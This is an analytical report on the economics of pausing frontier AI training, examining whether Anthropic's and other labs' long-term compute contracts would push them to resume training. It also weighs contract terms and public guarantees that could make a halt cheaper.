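A small resale market already exists. In December 2026, brokers told The Information that some AI developers were reselling rented capacity that sat idle between training runs (Faisal 2026, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*). One was a well-known startup whose main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. A gap between training runs is much like a short halt, so these sales are fairly direct evidence that a single lab could recover some of its payments during a halt.

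A lab's contract may not allow it to resell computing capacity. Standard cloud terms commonly bar customers from doing so without the supplier's permission, and the terms that the largest labs have negotiated are mostly secret. A cloud company has reason to refuse, because the lab would compete with it for customers. Some suppliers do permit resale. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes startups whose whole business is to lease capacity from cloud companies and resell it.

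A lab that cannot resell chips can still sell what they produce, since a ban on resale does not normally stop a customer from running its own service. It can also ask the supplier to take the capacity back and lower the bill, in which case R is the reduction. Suppliers may agree if they expect to find a better-paying customer. In November 2026, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting from SpaceX around mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to have the capacity back, though he thought the opposite was more likely (凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026)).

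Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, and SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per chip per hour, according to SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. At that price, the cluster would bring in about $2.2 billion a year.

Anthropic's original deal came to about $5.27 per chip per hour, if the initial payment of $1.25 billion a month covered the 325,000 chips that 凤凰网 reports. SpaceX would recover about 95 percent of that average price if it got the $5 it is asking. The comparison is rough because the average includes newer chips.

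### What chips rent for

R depends heavily on when the lab signed its contract, because rental prices have changed so much. The founder of the price tracker Silicon Data says in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents fell for every type of chip in 2025. Rents then rose in 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes chips as very hard to find early that year.

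In the spring, the hourly rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months, according to gmays in *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three, and OpenAI's finance chief said a lack of compute meant "tough trades" between projects. On an index from the data company Ornn, the B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for about $9.95 an hour by November 8 and $8.92 by early December.

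The table shows R as a share of F for two labs, one that signed at the spring price and one at the November peak.

| Price the lab signed at | It sublets at $8.92 | It sublets at $4.08 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.08 an hour | 219% | 100% |
| $9.95 an hour | 90% | 41% |

The lab with the old contract could halt, sublet its chips and make money, while the one that signed at the peak would lose money on every chip it sublet. But these prices are for fairly small, short rentals, and a lab with a gigawatt to fill would have to accept less. Other indexes also put the December price lower, at $8.24 (S&P) and $6.62 (SemiAnalysis), according to Сизов (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*.

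Prices on longer contracts are a better guide to a long halt, and they are worse for labs. According to Faisal, The Information reported that prices on some long-term leases fell 30 to 40 percent within a few weeks. A lab that signed just before such a fall and sublet just after it would recover 60 to 70 percent of its payment. The 60 percent in the example is therefore plausible for a single lab in a weakening market, but pessimistic for a lab that signed early.

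Rents also depend on a cluster's size. SpaceX has cut its rents for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what it charges large customers such as Anthropic. Musk says that rents are still rising sharply for large clusters with fast links and falling for small ones without them (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026)), though he has an interest in saying so because SpaceX rents out clusters. If he is right, a lab that halted alone would be giving up the kind of capacity that other labs most want.

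This could change within a year. SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September, and Musk expects to add about 10 more in 2027. Cheah's *$2 H100s* describes how an earlier shortage ended with rents for the H100, then the leading chip, collapsing to about $2 an hour, which hurt chip owners.

### When every lab halts

The market recently absorbed about as much capacity as the example campus has. New American restrictions led suppliers to drop Chinese customers in November. The head of one small cloud company estimated that this would bring perhaps 1 gigawatt back onto the market, which he called a lot but too little to cause a glut. Сизов reports that Ornn saw a single dip in short-term rents. If one lab halted training on one campus, the effect would probably be similar.

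An industry-wide halt would free far more chips, and the remaining inference could often run on the smaller clusters whose rents are already falling.

How far earnings would drop depends on how much more inference people buy when it gets cheaper. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and Ramp, which tracks company spending, have both recently found that total spending on AI has stalled as prices have fallen, with customers increasing their use only enough to keep their bills about the same.

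Suppose that pattern holds, and that the labs together use 30 percent of their compute for customers and 70 percent for research. If a halt frees all the research compute, 3.3 times as much capacity has to share the same spending, and each chip earns 30 percent of what it did. The general formula is

earnings per chip, relative to before = 0.3 / (0.3 + share of compute freed)

The last column below applies this to the example campus, assuming its chips would have earned the full $12 billion from inference before the halt.

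| Share of the labs' compute freed | Earnings per chip | Added by the fixed contract |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | $3.0 billion a year |
| 35% | 46% | $6.5 billion a year |
| 70% | 30% | $8.4 billion a year |

The first row is closer to a halt that covers only frontier training runs, and the last row is closer to one that also stops research. The estimate is crude. It leaves out the chips that buyers other than the labs' customers would take, and it assumes that the labs would put every freed chip to work at once, though they might hold some back to support prices.

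Some investors expect demand to grow much faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs a hedge fund with a large stake in Anthropic, predicts rents of hundreds of dollars an hour. But he predicts this because he thinks AI will increasingly improve itself, which a halt at every lab would be meant to stop or slow. His forecast therefore supports a high R mainly when one lab halts alone.

### Total commitments as the price of a halt

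Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments is the wrong measure of what a halt would cost, because it runs to 2045, includes capacity for serving customers, and is mostly owed whether or not Anthropic halts. On the example campus, the contract adds $4.8 billion to the cost of a one-year halt with R at 60 percent, while counting the full commitment would give $60 billion.

A better estimate for Anthropic starts from the $70.7 billion that falls due in the year to September 2027. If 73 percent of that pays for research, halting all of the research would free about $52 billion of capacity.

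| Freed capacity earns | Added by fixed payments, one year | Share of the $900.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of its cost | None | None |
| 60% | About $21 billion | 2.3% |
| 30% | About $36 billion | 4.0% |

Even these figures are probably too high for a halt like the one Anthropic has begun, which leaves smaller experiments running. They are also based on every payment being fixed, although Anthropic can end the SpaceXAI agreements on 90 days' notice.

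Fixed payments add to the cost of halting when the freed chips can't earn their full cost, so the payments can't always be dismissed as sunk. If every lab halted and each chip earned 30 percent of its cost, a lab on the example campus would be $8.4 billion a year worse off than one that could hand its chips back.

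## Whether the obligations create pressure to resume training

A halt can cost a lab billions of dollars a year without anyone pressing to end it. For the cost to shorten a halt, it has to fall on people who can restart training, or who can influence those who can, and restarting has to look better to them than their other options. Anyone who expects this to happen has to accept five premises:

1. The payments continue during a halt.
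2. Other uses of the chips do not earn enough to cover them.
3. The lab's revenue weakens without new models.
4. The people who decide when to resume answer to those who are losing money.
5. They would rather resume training than renegotiate the contracts.

Most of these are more plausible in some halts than in others, and the number of labs that stop makes the biggest difference.

### Payments during a halt

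A lab that chooses to halt training still owes nearly everything it owed before, because a voluntary halt doesn't legally excuse it from paying. Anthropic, for example, has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses their services.

However, Anthropic could escape some of its other commitments, since $213.8 billion is conditional or terminable and the SpaceXAI agreements have a 90-day exit. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the longer-term committed payments, which exclude both groups, at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. Anthropic would therefore still owe roughly two thirds of that year's bill even if it used every exit immediately. The paper also notes that the SpaceXAI capacity could end before its replacement arrives. A lab that planned to resume training soon would have good reason to keep paying for the SpaceXAI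 capacity.

Whether the chips can earn back their cost depends mostly on how many labs halt. A lab that halts alone can serve more customers or rent the chips to competitors. Kahn reports that, by Anthropic's account, each dollar it spends on computing brings in over two dollars of sales. Extra customers would probably bring in less per dollar of computing, but the lab needs only one dollar to cover its payments. If every lab halted and also stopped research, each chip might earn only about 30 percent of its cost. The second premise is therefore doubtful for a single lab and fairly strong for a broad halt.

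### Customers' freedom to leave

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay for what they use. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

Kahn reports that at the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of business under contract but not yet delivered. That is less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter pace, and the payments due in the year to September 2027 are more than six times that $10.8 billion.

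Customers also seem to notice when a lab's models fall behind. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent from the first quarter to the second, but only 47 percent from the second to the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to competitors', and mentions claims that the season also hurt demand. If a few months of less popular models can slow growth this much, a year without a new model could hurt revenue more.

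But slower growth would still increase revenue. Customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much as before, according to figures in Rijo. Many businesses are probably still finding uses for the models they already have, and switching takes work once they have built products around a model. Anthropic has also been offering large customers lower prices in exchange for multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

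Some customers may cut their AI spending even if labs keep releasing new models. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40 percent reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 percent. A better model might keep these customers, but a lower price might too, and a lab with spare chips could afford to offer one.

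The danger is greatest for a lab that halts alone while its competitors release better models. If Anthropic started a year at its third-quarter sales pace and then lost 5 percent of its sales every month, it would take in about $18 billion less over the year than if sales had stayed level.

If every lab halted training, customers would have no newer model to switch to. They could still move to a cheaper one, and the labs would have a lot of spare capacity to undercut each other on price. Developers outside the agreement could also catch up. A reasonable guess is that revenue would level off rather than collapse. That could still be a serious problem for Anthropic, because it signed its contracts expecting to grow. It told investors that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

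### How long Anthropic could keep paying

Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and $70.7 billion of obligations due over the following year. At that rate, the cash and investments would last about 22 months if the company had no revenue and no other costs.

This calculation leaves out three large items. First, the yearly bill rises to an average of $117 billion after the first year. Second, Anthropic has raised more money since September, selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each in November for $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Third, it has staff and other operating costs, which came to about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding compute and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. That is about $23 billion a year, though some of it is probably share-based pay, which uses no cash.

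| No revenue, starting in October 2026 | Money lasts |
|---|---|
| $131.9 billion, with a level bill of $70.7 billion a year | 22 months |
| With the bill rising to $117 billion after the first year | 18 months |
| With the money from the share sale as well | 26 months |
| With other costs of $23 billion a year as well | 22 months |

So the corrections roughly cancel out. Anthropic also had $14.8 billion of undrawn credit, according to Sean, but at the later rate of spending this would last little more than a month.

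The lab would still earn revenue during a training halt because it would keep serving customers. The next table keeps all the corrections and holds revenue constant.

| Revenue compared with the third-quarter pace | Revenue per year | Money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22 months |
| Half | $34 billion | 29 months |
| The same | $68 billion | 43 months |
| One and a half times | $102 billion | Past 2030 |

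Even if revenue held at the third-quarter pace, Anthropic would be spending its savings, though it would use only $26 billion of its $211 billion in the first year. To break even, it would need revenue about 38 percent higher in the first year and about twice as high after that. If Anthropic did not have to make a quarter of the later payments, because they were conditional or terminable, its savings would last past 2030.

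Pressure to resume training would start before the money ran out. If revenue stayed level, Anthropic would run out of money after about 43 months, but directors who wanted to keep at least $100 billion in reserve would reach that limit after about 26. They might also act earlier, as soon as they expected to reach it.

In a February 2026 interview, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said he could not buy $1 trillion a year of compute for 2027, even though the company's growth at the time pointed to revenue of that size (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). If revenue came to $800 billion instead, he said, nothing could save the company, and being "off by a year" in the rate of growth would be enough to bankrupt it.

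A year-long halt could put a lab off by a year in this way. But Amodei was explaining why Anthropic would not buy that much, and the contracts it did sign leave far more room for error. On the figures above, a year of flat revenue would be expensive but survivable. Several years would be much more dangerous because the payments due keep rising.

### Labs and cloud companies with less money

Anthropic is unusually well placed to wait out a halt. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At that rate, each $10 billion in cash would last less than six months, or somewhat longer if some of the costs were non-cash. OpenAI's revenue and spending have both changed considerably since then, so this is only a rough guide to how long cash would last at a lab that was losing money before it halted.

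A cloud company can run out of cash even faster if its customer stops paying. On the example campus, it owes $9.3 billion a year for rent, loan payments and running costs. With $2 billion in cash and no other income, it would last less than three months. A new customer paying $6 billion a year would extend that to about seven months, though the company might breach its loan covenant well before then.

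But the cloud company does not have this problem as long as the lab keeps paying. Anthropic's reserves therefore also protect its suppliers, and during a halt of about a year, they would have little financial reason to demand that Anthropic resume training.

### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Several of Anthropic's suppliers have more at stake than their contracts. According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026, when it agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in return for Anthropic's ten-year spending commitment.

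Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion if Anthropic defaulted on its chip lease. According to Epoch AI, Google conditionally backs the rent that supports about $15.2 billion of debt for five data center projects, where the small cloud company Fluidstack will supply capacity to Anthropic.

These companies have different interests. A guarantor mainly wants Anthropic to stay solvent, and might prefer a cautious halt over a race that ends in a costly accident. A shareholder also wants Anthropic to grow. Google is a supplier, shareholder, guarantor and competitor, so if Anthropic alone stopped training, Google might lose money on its Anthropic shares but gain customers for its own models.

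For a supplier with a large stake in Anthropic, the shares could easily matter more than the contract. Anthropic's market value was about $1.42 trillion at the end of November. If a supplier owned a tenth of the company (an invented figure) and the shares fell by 10 percent, the supplier would lose about $14 billion. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year. The supplier could lose that much on its shares even if Anthropic owed no fixed payments.

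Anthropic's suppliers have few formal ways to force it to resume training. According to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mostly hold nonvoting shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the people its conduct affects.

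This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, at least for Anthropic. Shareholders who wanted training to resume could complain or sell, but they could not easily replace the board. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company and, together with employees, can overrule the trust. If so, a halt would last about as long as the founders wanted it to.

Founders can still feel commercial pressure without anyone outvoting them. Amodei has admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). Suppliers can also withhold money they have not yet invested, since Google and Amazon both attached conditions to their further funding. Under a take-or-pay contract, the lab must pay for chips even when they are idle, so its managers would face financial pressure during a halt even if no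 outsider pressed them.

### The stock market

Anthropic has been listed only since November 19. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that going public would bring pressure for "predictable growth and profitability". A low share price would make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and harder to keep staff whose pay depends on those shares.

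So far, investors have not punished Anthropic for slowing down. Its shares rose to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, adding about $190 billion to its value, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). Shares in its suppliers Broadcom and Nvidia also rose, by 3.8 percent and 1.4 percent. 정 suggests that the company's caution made investors trust it more, but also that some were looking for a bargain, since the shares had been below their listing price the week before.

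The suppliers' gains suggest investors were not worried that delays would quickly spread to chip orders, although they may have regarded six weeks as trivial. A lab's shares also do not always move with its suppliers'. Deutscher (2026) reported in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* that Anthropic's shares rose on November 25 while those of AI infrastructure companies fell. A fall in suppliers' share prices would therefore not necessarily put pressure on the lab by lowering the lab's own share price.

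Investors could react very differently to a long halt. Those who bought shares expecting fast growth might tolerate a safety delay that ended in January, but sell if the company gave no date for resuming training.

### Why a lab might renegotiate first

Resuming training does not reduce any of the lab's bills. It helps only if the new model brings in more money. Suppose the lab on the example campus needs six months to train, test and release a model. It would pay another $6 billion for compute before the model earned anything. If the cloud company agreed to defer half of those payments, the lab would keep $3 billion during the six months, though it would have to pay that money later.

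A lab that is short of cash should therefore try to change its contracts first, as companies in similar trouble have often done. Oil companies and rig owners agreed on lower standby rates during the 2010 drilling ban. Anthropic and SpaceX have amended their agreements since June, though only to enlarge them. Anthropic may not need to renegotiate some of its chip rent, because it can pay Broadcom with notes.

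A lab that halted voluntarily can resume training on its own. This is a big advantage over renegotiating, which requires the agreement of each supplier and, in some cases, the supplier's lenders. A plan for a better model may also attract new investors long before the model is ready, so resuming could appeal even to a lab with only a few months of cash left.

If every lab halted, suppliers would have fewer other customers and more reason to accept less money. They would also have their own loans to pay, and several might run short of cash at the same time. A large cloud company could afford to give a lab an extra year to pay, while a specialist with one campus and a strict lender might not be able to.

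The fifth premise is thus the weakest of the five for a halt of a few months. It becomes more plausible when the lab needs money that investors will provide only for a new model. Under a government order, the lab cannot choose to resume training and would have to persuade the government to allow it.

### Pressure on governments

Governments do not owe the payments, but their decisions affect companies that do. Such companies can organize quickly, as the response to the 2010 drilling ban shows. That June, less than a month after the ban began, a federal judge in New Orleans blocked it in a lawsuit led by Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply vessels for the rigs. The government issued a new ban three weeks later, then lifted it early after adopting new safety rules.

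Hornbeck was a supplier to the industry and did not drill for oil itself. This fits a general pattern in which the companies that lose income from a halt have the most reason to fight it. Take-or-pay contracts can reduce suppliers' opposition to a halt and increase the lab's, because the suppliers keep getting paid and the lab bears the loss. If a halt legally excused the lab from paying, more of the lobbying would come from cloud companies, landlords and their lenders.

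Local governments could also lose revenue. In 2024, Virginia's legislative audit commission found that data centers supplied between less than 1 percent and 31 percent of local revenue in five localities with established data center markets. Much of this comes from taxes on buildings and computer equipment, which owners owe even when the chips are idle. A short halt would therefore hardly affect this revenue, but a long one could reduce it if owners stopped replacing old chips and the taxable value of their equipment fell.

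Jobs depend more on construction than on whether the chips run. The same commission found that a typical Virginia data center employed about 50 people once open, but around 1,500 at the height of construction. Canceling a planned campus would therefore eliminate far more jobs than halting training at a finished one. Local officials near a half-built site would have a strong reason to complain, especially if the developer blamed the halt.

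A national government might worry more about a recession. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of the US economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced roughly half as much growth in other parts of the economy. The figures are more than a year old, but AI spending has grown since.

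A training halt would reduce this investment only if companies cut their orders. Existing contracts would keep much of the construction going for a while, so a halt of a few months might do little economic damage. A halt with no clear end could hurt investment quickly, because companies would hesitate to sign new contracts. A government that imposed a halt during a slump in share prices could also expect much of the blame for the slump, whether or not the halt caused it. American share prices reportedly had their worst November since 2008 this year, partly because of doubts about returns on AI.

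### Anthropic's delay as a test

Anthropic delayed its next frontier model while nearly all of these contracts were in force. The delay is evidence against the view that the obligations create pressure to resume training, because fixed payments did not stop a lab from giving up training time. Amodei left open the possibility of a longer delay, and he has also written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

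But the delay put very little strain on Anthropic's finances. Six weeks of commitments cost about $8.2 billion, or about 4 percent of the $211 billion it had after its initial public offering, which the Associated Press called the largest on record. The proceeds had arrived only about ten days earlier, and the company was still selling Claude. A lab with little cash might have decided differently.

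Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, apart from letting in outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic delayed its own training by six weeks without waiting for competitors, so that reading was too strong, though it could still be right about a delay of a year. Amodei's second essay combined the company's voluntary steps with a call for laws that would bind everyone, as one would expect from a lab willing to give up some of its lead but afraid of losing all of it.

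OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 provide a little more evidence. The company paused despite large losses the year before, and resumed within two weeks each time. Pressure from its obligations could explain the quick restarts, but a simpler explanation could be that it had fixed the immediate security problem. No one has yet halted training long enough for rising bills to become an obvious reason to resume.

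### Rivalry and reluctance to halt

Much of the pressure that appears to come from debt would exist without it. Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, presents AI that speeds up its own development as central to the business and warns that Anthropic will lose to its competitors if it does not develop such AI. A lab with no loans and fully flexible contracts would face the same competitive pressure.

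Anthropic also has a strategic reason to stay ahead. Amodei argues that a leading lab has more power to get others to copy its safety practices, but acknowledges that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this amounts to racing toward superintelligence in order to improve how everyone else races. Canceling the compute contracts would not remove Anthropic's motive to influence the industry.

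When Amodei explains why he opposes a general pause, he cites authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. He does not mention debt, but this is only weak evidence that debt plays no part, because the head of a newly listed company has good reason not to tell investors that its contracts limit its choices.

Reluctance to halt differs from pressure to resume because it arises before any money has been lost. A lab may look at its future bills, imagine its revenue leveling off, and decide never to stop training. Once a halt begins, pressure to resume starts low and grows as the lab's reserves shrink. A lab willing to halt for six weeks could therefore be very unwilling to announce a two-year halt, even if it had enough money for both.

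Rivalry and debt are also strongest in different halts.

| | One lab halts | Every lab halts |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of falling behind | Strong | Weak, except toward developers outside the halt |
| Income from freed chips | Probably most of their cost | Perhaps 30% of their cost, if research stops too |
| Customers | May leave for newer models | Have no newer models, but can demand lower prices |
| Likely source of pressure to resume | Mostly competition | Obligations and stalled growth |

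A lab that halts training alone may say it must resume because it cannot afford its lease, power and debt payments, when it mainly fears its competitors. Offering it relief from those payments would be one way to tell. If it still wanted to resume, competition would be the better explanation. If every lab had halted, relief would be more likely to change whether the lab wanted to resume, because its competitors would no longer be moving ahead.

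## Contract terms and public guarantees that would make a halt cheaper

A lab can negotiate relief from its payments before it halts training, and a government can provide relief once the halt begins. The choice between them mostly determines who bears the loss, because neither reduces the cost of the chips, the building or the loan.

| Tool | How it works | Who bears the loss | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
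| Suspension clause | The lab pays less during a defined halt | The cloud company, unless the lab pays later | In oil drilling, as standby rates; no lab has disclosed one |
| Termination for convenience | The lab can leave for any reason by paying a fixed fee | The lab up to the fee, the cloud company beyond it | Yes, in US government contracts, though without a fixed fee |
| Shorter term | The lab commits for months instead of years | The lab through higher prices, then the cloud company if no new customer comes | Yes |
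| Cash reserve | The lab sets money aside for its bills during a halt | The lab | For loan payments, but not for halts |
| Standstill on defaults | A law stops creditors from acting on missed payments for a time | Creditors, who have to wait | In bankruptcy and some past emergencies |
| Public purchase | A government buys or rents idle capacity | Taxpayers | For farmland; only proposed for chips |

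### Suspending payment on the example campus

Suppose the lab on the example campus halts training for a year, after the cloud company has made two of its five loan payments. Even with the campus completely shut down, the cloud company would owe about $9 billion that year, including staff and upkeep. A clause that let the lab pay nothing could therefore bankrupt a small cloud company. If the lab suspended $3 billion of its $12 billion in payments, the cloud company could just about pay its bills. If the loan required a coverage ratio of 1.35, the lab could suspend only about $0.8 billion.

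A bigger saving needs the lender's consent. If the lender accepts interest-only payments of about $1.3 billion for the year of the halt and extends the loan by a year, the cloud company's costs fall to about $4 billion. The lab could pay that amount as a standby rate and extend its contract by a year at the full price.

| Freed chips would earn | Net cost if the lab keeps the chips | Cost at the standby rate |
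|---|---|---|
| 60% of the payment | $4.8 billion | $4 billion |
| 30% of the payment | $8.4 billion | $4 billion |
| Nothing | $12 billion | $4 billion |

The clause is worth little to a lab that halts alone and can use its chips to serve more customers, but far more if every lab halts and the chips have few other uses. Even then, the lab must pay $12 billion in the sixth year for older chips, and the cloud company receives a year's profit late. The lender is still owed $16.1 billion on chips that are a year older.

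The contract also has to define a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. A contract could use a similar threshold. It would also have to name someone to decide whether the lab had stopped.

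If a
 clause cut a lab's bill by $8 billion during a halt, a lab short of cash might declare one just to get the reduction. The cloud company could insist that only a government order triggers the clause, but the clause would then exclude every training halt so far, since the labs chose them all.

An outside evaluator could instead certify that the lab had stopped frontier training at every supplier. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. The cloud company could also slow the connections between chips. Scher and colleagues note that training needs much faster connections than inference, so the lab could keep serving customers but would struggle to train in secret.

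The standby payment and the longer contract would further discourage abuse. A lab that wanted the clause on those terms might be close to default anyway, and its supplier might prefer $4 billion and an extra year of the contract to a claim in bankruptcy. The objection is strong against a clause that lets the lab stop paying whenever it likes, but much weaker against one with a standby rate and an outside check.

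### Paying a fee to leave

Termination for convenience suits longer halts. After two years, the lab on the example campus still owes $36 billion. If it could leave by paying the $16.1 billion outstanding on the chip loan plus one year's rent, it would owe $18.1 billion instead.

The fee is half of what the lab owes, but the lab also gives up the chips if it leaves. If the chips would earn 60 percent of the lab's payment, staying costs a net $14.4 billion over the remaining three years, which is less than the fee, so the lab should stay. If they would earn only 30 percent, the fee is worth paying for a halt of more than about two years.

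The cloud company could make a net gain if it quickly found another customer, because it would collect both the fee and new payments. A fairer clause would refund part of the fee in that case. The 90-day notice clause in Anthropic's SpaceXAI agreements has no reported fee, but few suppliers with large loans could offer those terms.

### The price of flexibility

Anthropic says its short-term capacity costs "significantly more" than multi-year capacity, without giving the size of the premium. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. A 13 percent premium on that capacity would equal its whole operating loss for the quarter, and a 20 percent premium would be about $830 million.

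Rental prices suggest that the premium grew during 2026. The table shows how much rents for Nvidia's B200 chip rose between May and November, based on Silicon Data figures reported in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

| Length of rental | Rise in price |
|---|---|
| Spot, with no long commitment | 28% |
| 12 months | 22% |
| 24 months | 14% |

Spot capacity became about 12 percent more expensive relative to a two-year contract in six months. These figures do not show how large the premium for spot capacity was.

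Advertised prices are a poor guide to the size of the premium for flexibility. In mid-October, the price of the older H100 was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing an advertised short-term price with a negotiated long-term one could therefore make flexibility look 29 percent more expensive even if there were no premium.

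Flexible contract terms may be getting cheaper. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. A supplier with unsold capacity has more reason to accept a shorter term or a halt clause. Labs that want these terms should ask for them when chips are plentiful, although they would also earn the least then from chips freed by a halt.

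For a single halt, holding a cash reserve could be cheaper than paying for a flexible contract. On the example campus, the lab would need $4.8 billion to cover a one-year halt if the chips earned 60 percent of its payment. Borrowing that amount at 9 percent and earning 4 percent on safe investments would cost $0.24 billion a year. A flexible contract priced 20 percent higher would cost an extra $2.4 billion a year.

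| Five years, including a one-year halt | Net cost |
|---|---|
| Fixed contract with a reserve | $54.0 billion |
| Flexible contract at a 20% premium | $57.6 billion |

The reserve would be too small if every lab halted and the chips earned only 30 percent. Directors might also be tempted to spend it on more chips. American nuclear operators commonly keep the money for dismantling their reactors in trusts outside their control. A lab could put its reserve in a similar trust, with trustees who release the money only during a defined halt.

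### Postponing defaults by law

A legal standstill gives companies time to renegotiate or wait for a halt to end. American bankruptcy law already stops most creditors from collecting once a company files, but it protects only that company. If a lab went bankrupt, its cloud provider would still have to pay its own lender.

Legislatures have sometimes gone further in emergencies. In 1933, Minnesota let courts postpone the loss of foreclosed homes and farms for up to about two years, provided the owners paid a reasonable rent. The Supreme Court upheld the law the following year in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell*.

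A similar law for a training halt would have to cover the whole chain of contracts. If it froze only the lab's missed payments, the cloud company on the example campus would owe about $9 billion a year with no income. If it also froze the loan for six months, about $3.15 billion of payments would come due later. The lender, and the insurers and pension funds whose money it had lent, would wait longer for repayment.

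A standstill can easily leave out the debts that matter most. Britain's 2020 insolvency law, for example, gives struggling companies a break from many existing debts, but not from bank loans. Lenders who expected a broader standstill would probably charge more for new loans, so borrowers would pay for some of the added protection in advance.

### A government that rents idle capacity

The US government already pays farmers yearly rent to take land out of production for 10 to 15 years, through its Conservation Reserve Program. A government could pay for idle chips in a similar way, or use the chips itself.

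| What the government pays for on the example campus | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| All the capacity at the lab's price | $12 billion |
| The cloud company's costs if the site shuts down | $9 billion |
| The lab's shortfall if freed chips earn 60% | $4.8 billion |

As a rough check on these sums, Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay in opening costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million. At that rate, the delay would cost a one-gigawatt site more than $5 billion. However, the estimate is for a site that opens late, not one that loses its main use after opening.

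A government could also limit its guarantee to defaults caused by a halt. Private guarantees already work similarly. In Anthropic's deal with the startup Volta, J.P. Morgan provided a $1.3 billion standby letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if certain conditions are met. According to Forkast, this moved credit risk from a seven-month-old company to established financial institutions. Banks charge a fee for such promises, which a government might be tempted to waive.

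Free guarantees would encourage overbuilding. Suppose a cloud company expects a 25 percent chance each year that a halt will leave the example campus with $9 billion of costs and no income. In a year without a halt, the campus makes $2.7 billion.

| Guarantee | Average yearly result for the cloud company |
|---|---|
| None | Loses $0.2 billion |
| Free, covering half its costs in a halt | Makes $0.9 billion |
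| Free, covering all its costs in a halt | Makes $2.0 billion |

Without a guarantee, the company shouldn't build, but even a half guarantee would change its decision. The government could remove the subsidy by charging the company the expected cost of a full guarantee, about $2.25 billion a year, or by covering only contracts signed before it announced the program. Limiting coverage to earlier contracts works only if companies don't expect another rescue.

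The US terrorism insurance program partly avoids this problem. The government shares insurers' losses from large attacks, but each insurer pays a deductible first, and the government can later recover some of its costs through surcharges on policies. A halt guarantee with similar terms would still give cloud companies a reason to be careful about what they build.

### Contracts held by a joint project

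Governments might develop frontier AI together and hold the compute contracts themselves. American federal agencies can usually terminate a contract for convenience. The agency then pays for completed work and reasonable winding-down costs, but not for the profit the contractor expected to make on the rest.

The federal government's right to end a contract for its own convenience is so well established that a court applied it to a contract that left it out. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army had canceled a housing project at a Louisiana base that it was closing, and the contractor did not recover its expected profits. Ending a contract this way can still be expensive, because the winding-down costs may include some unexpired rent and the lost value of specialized equipment.

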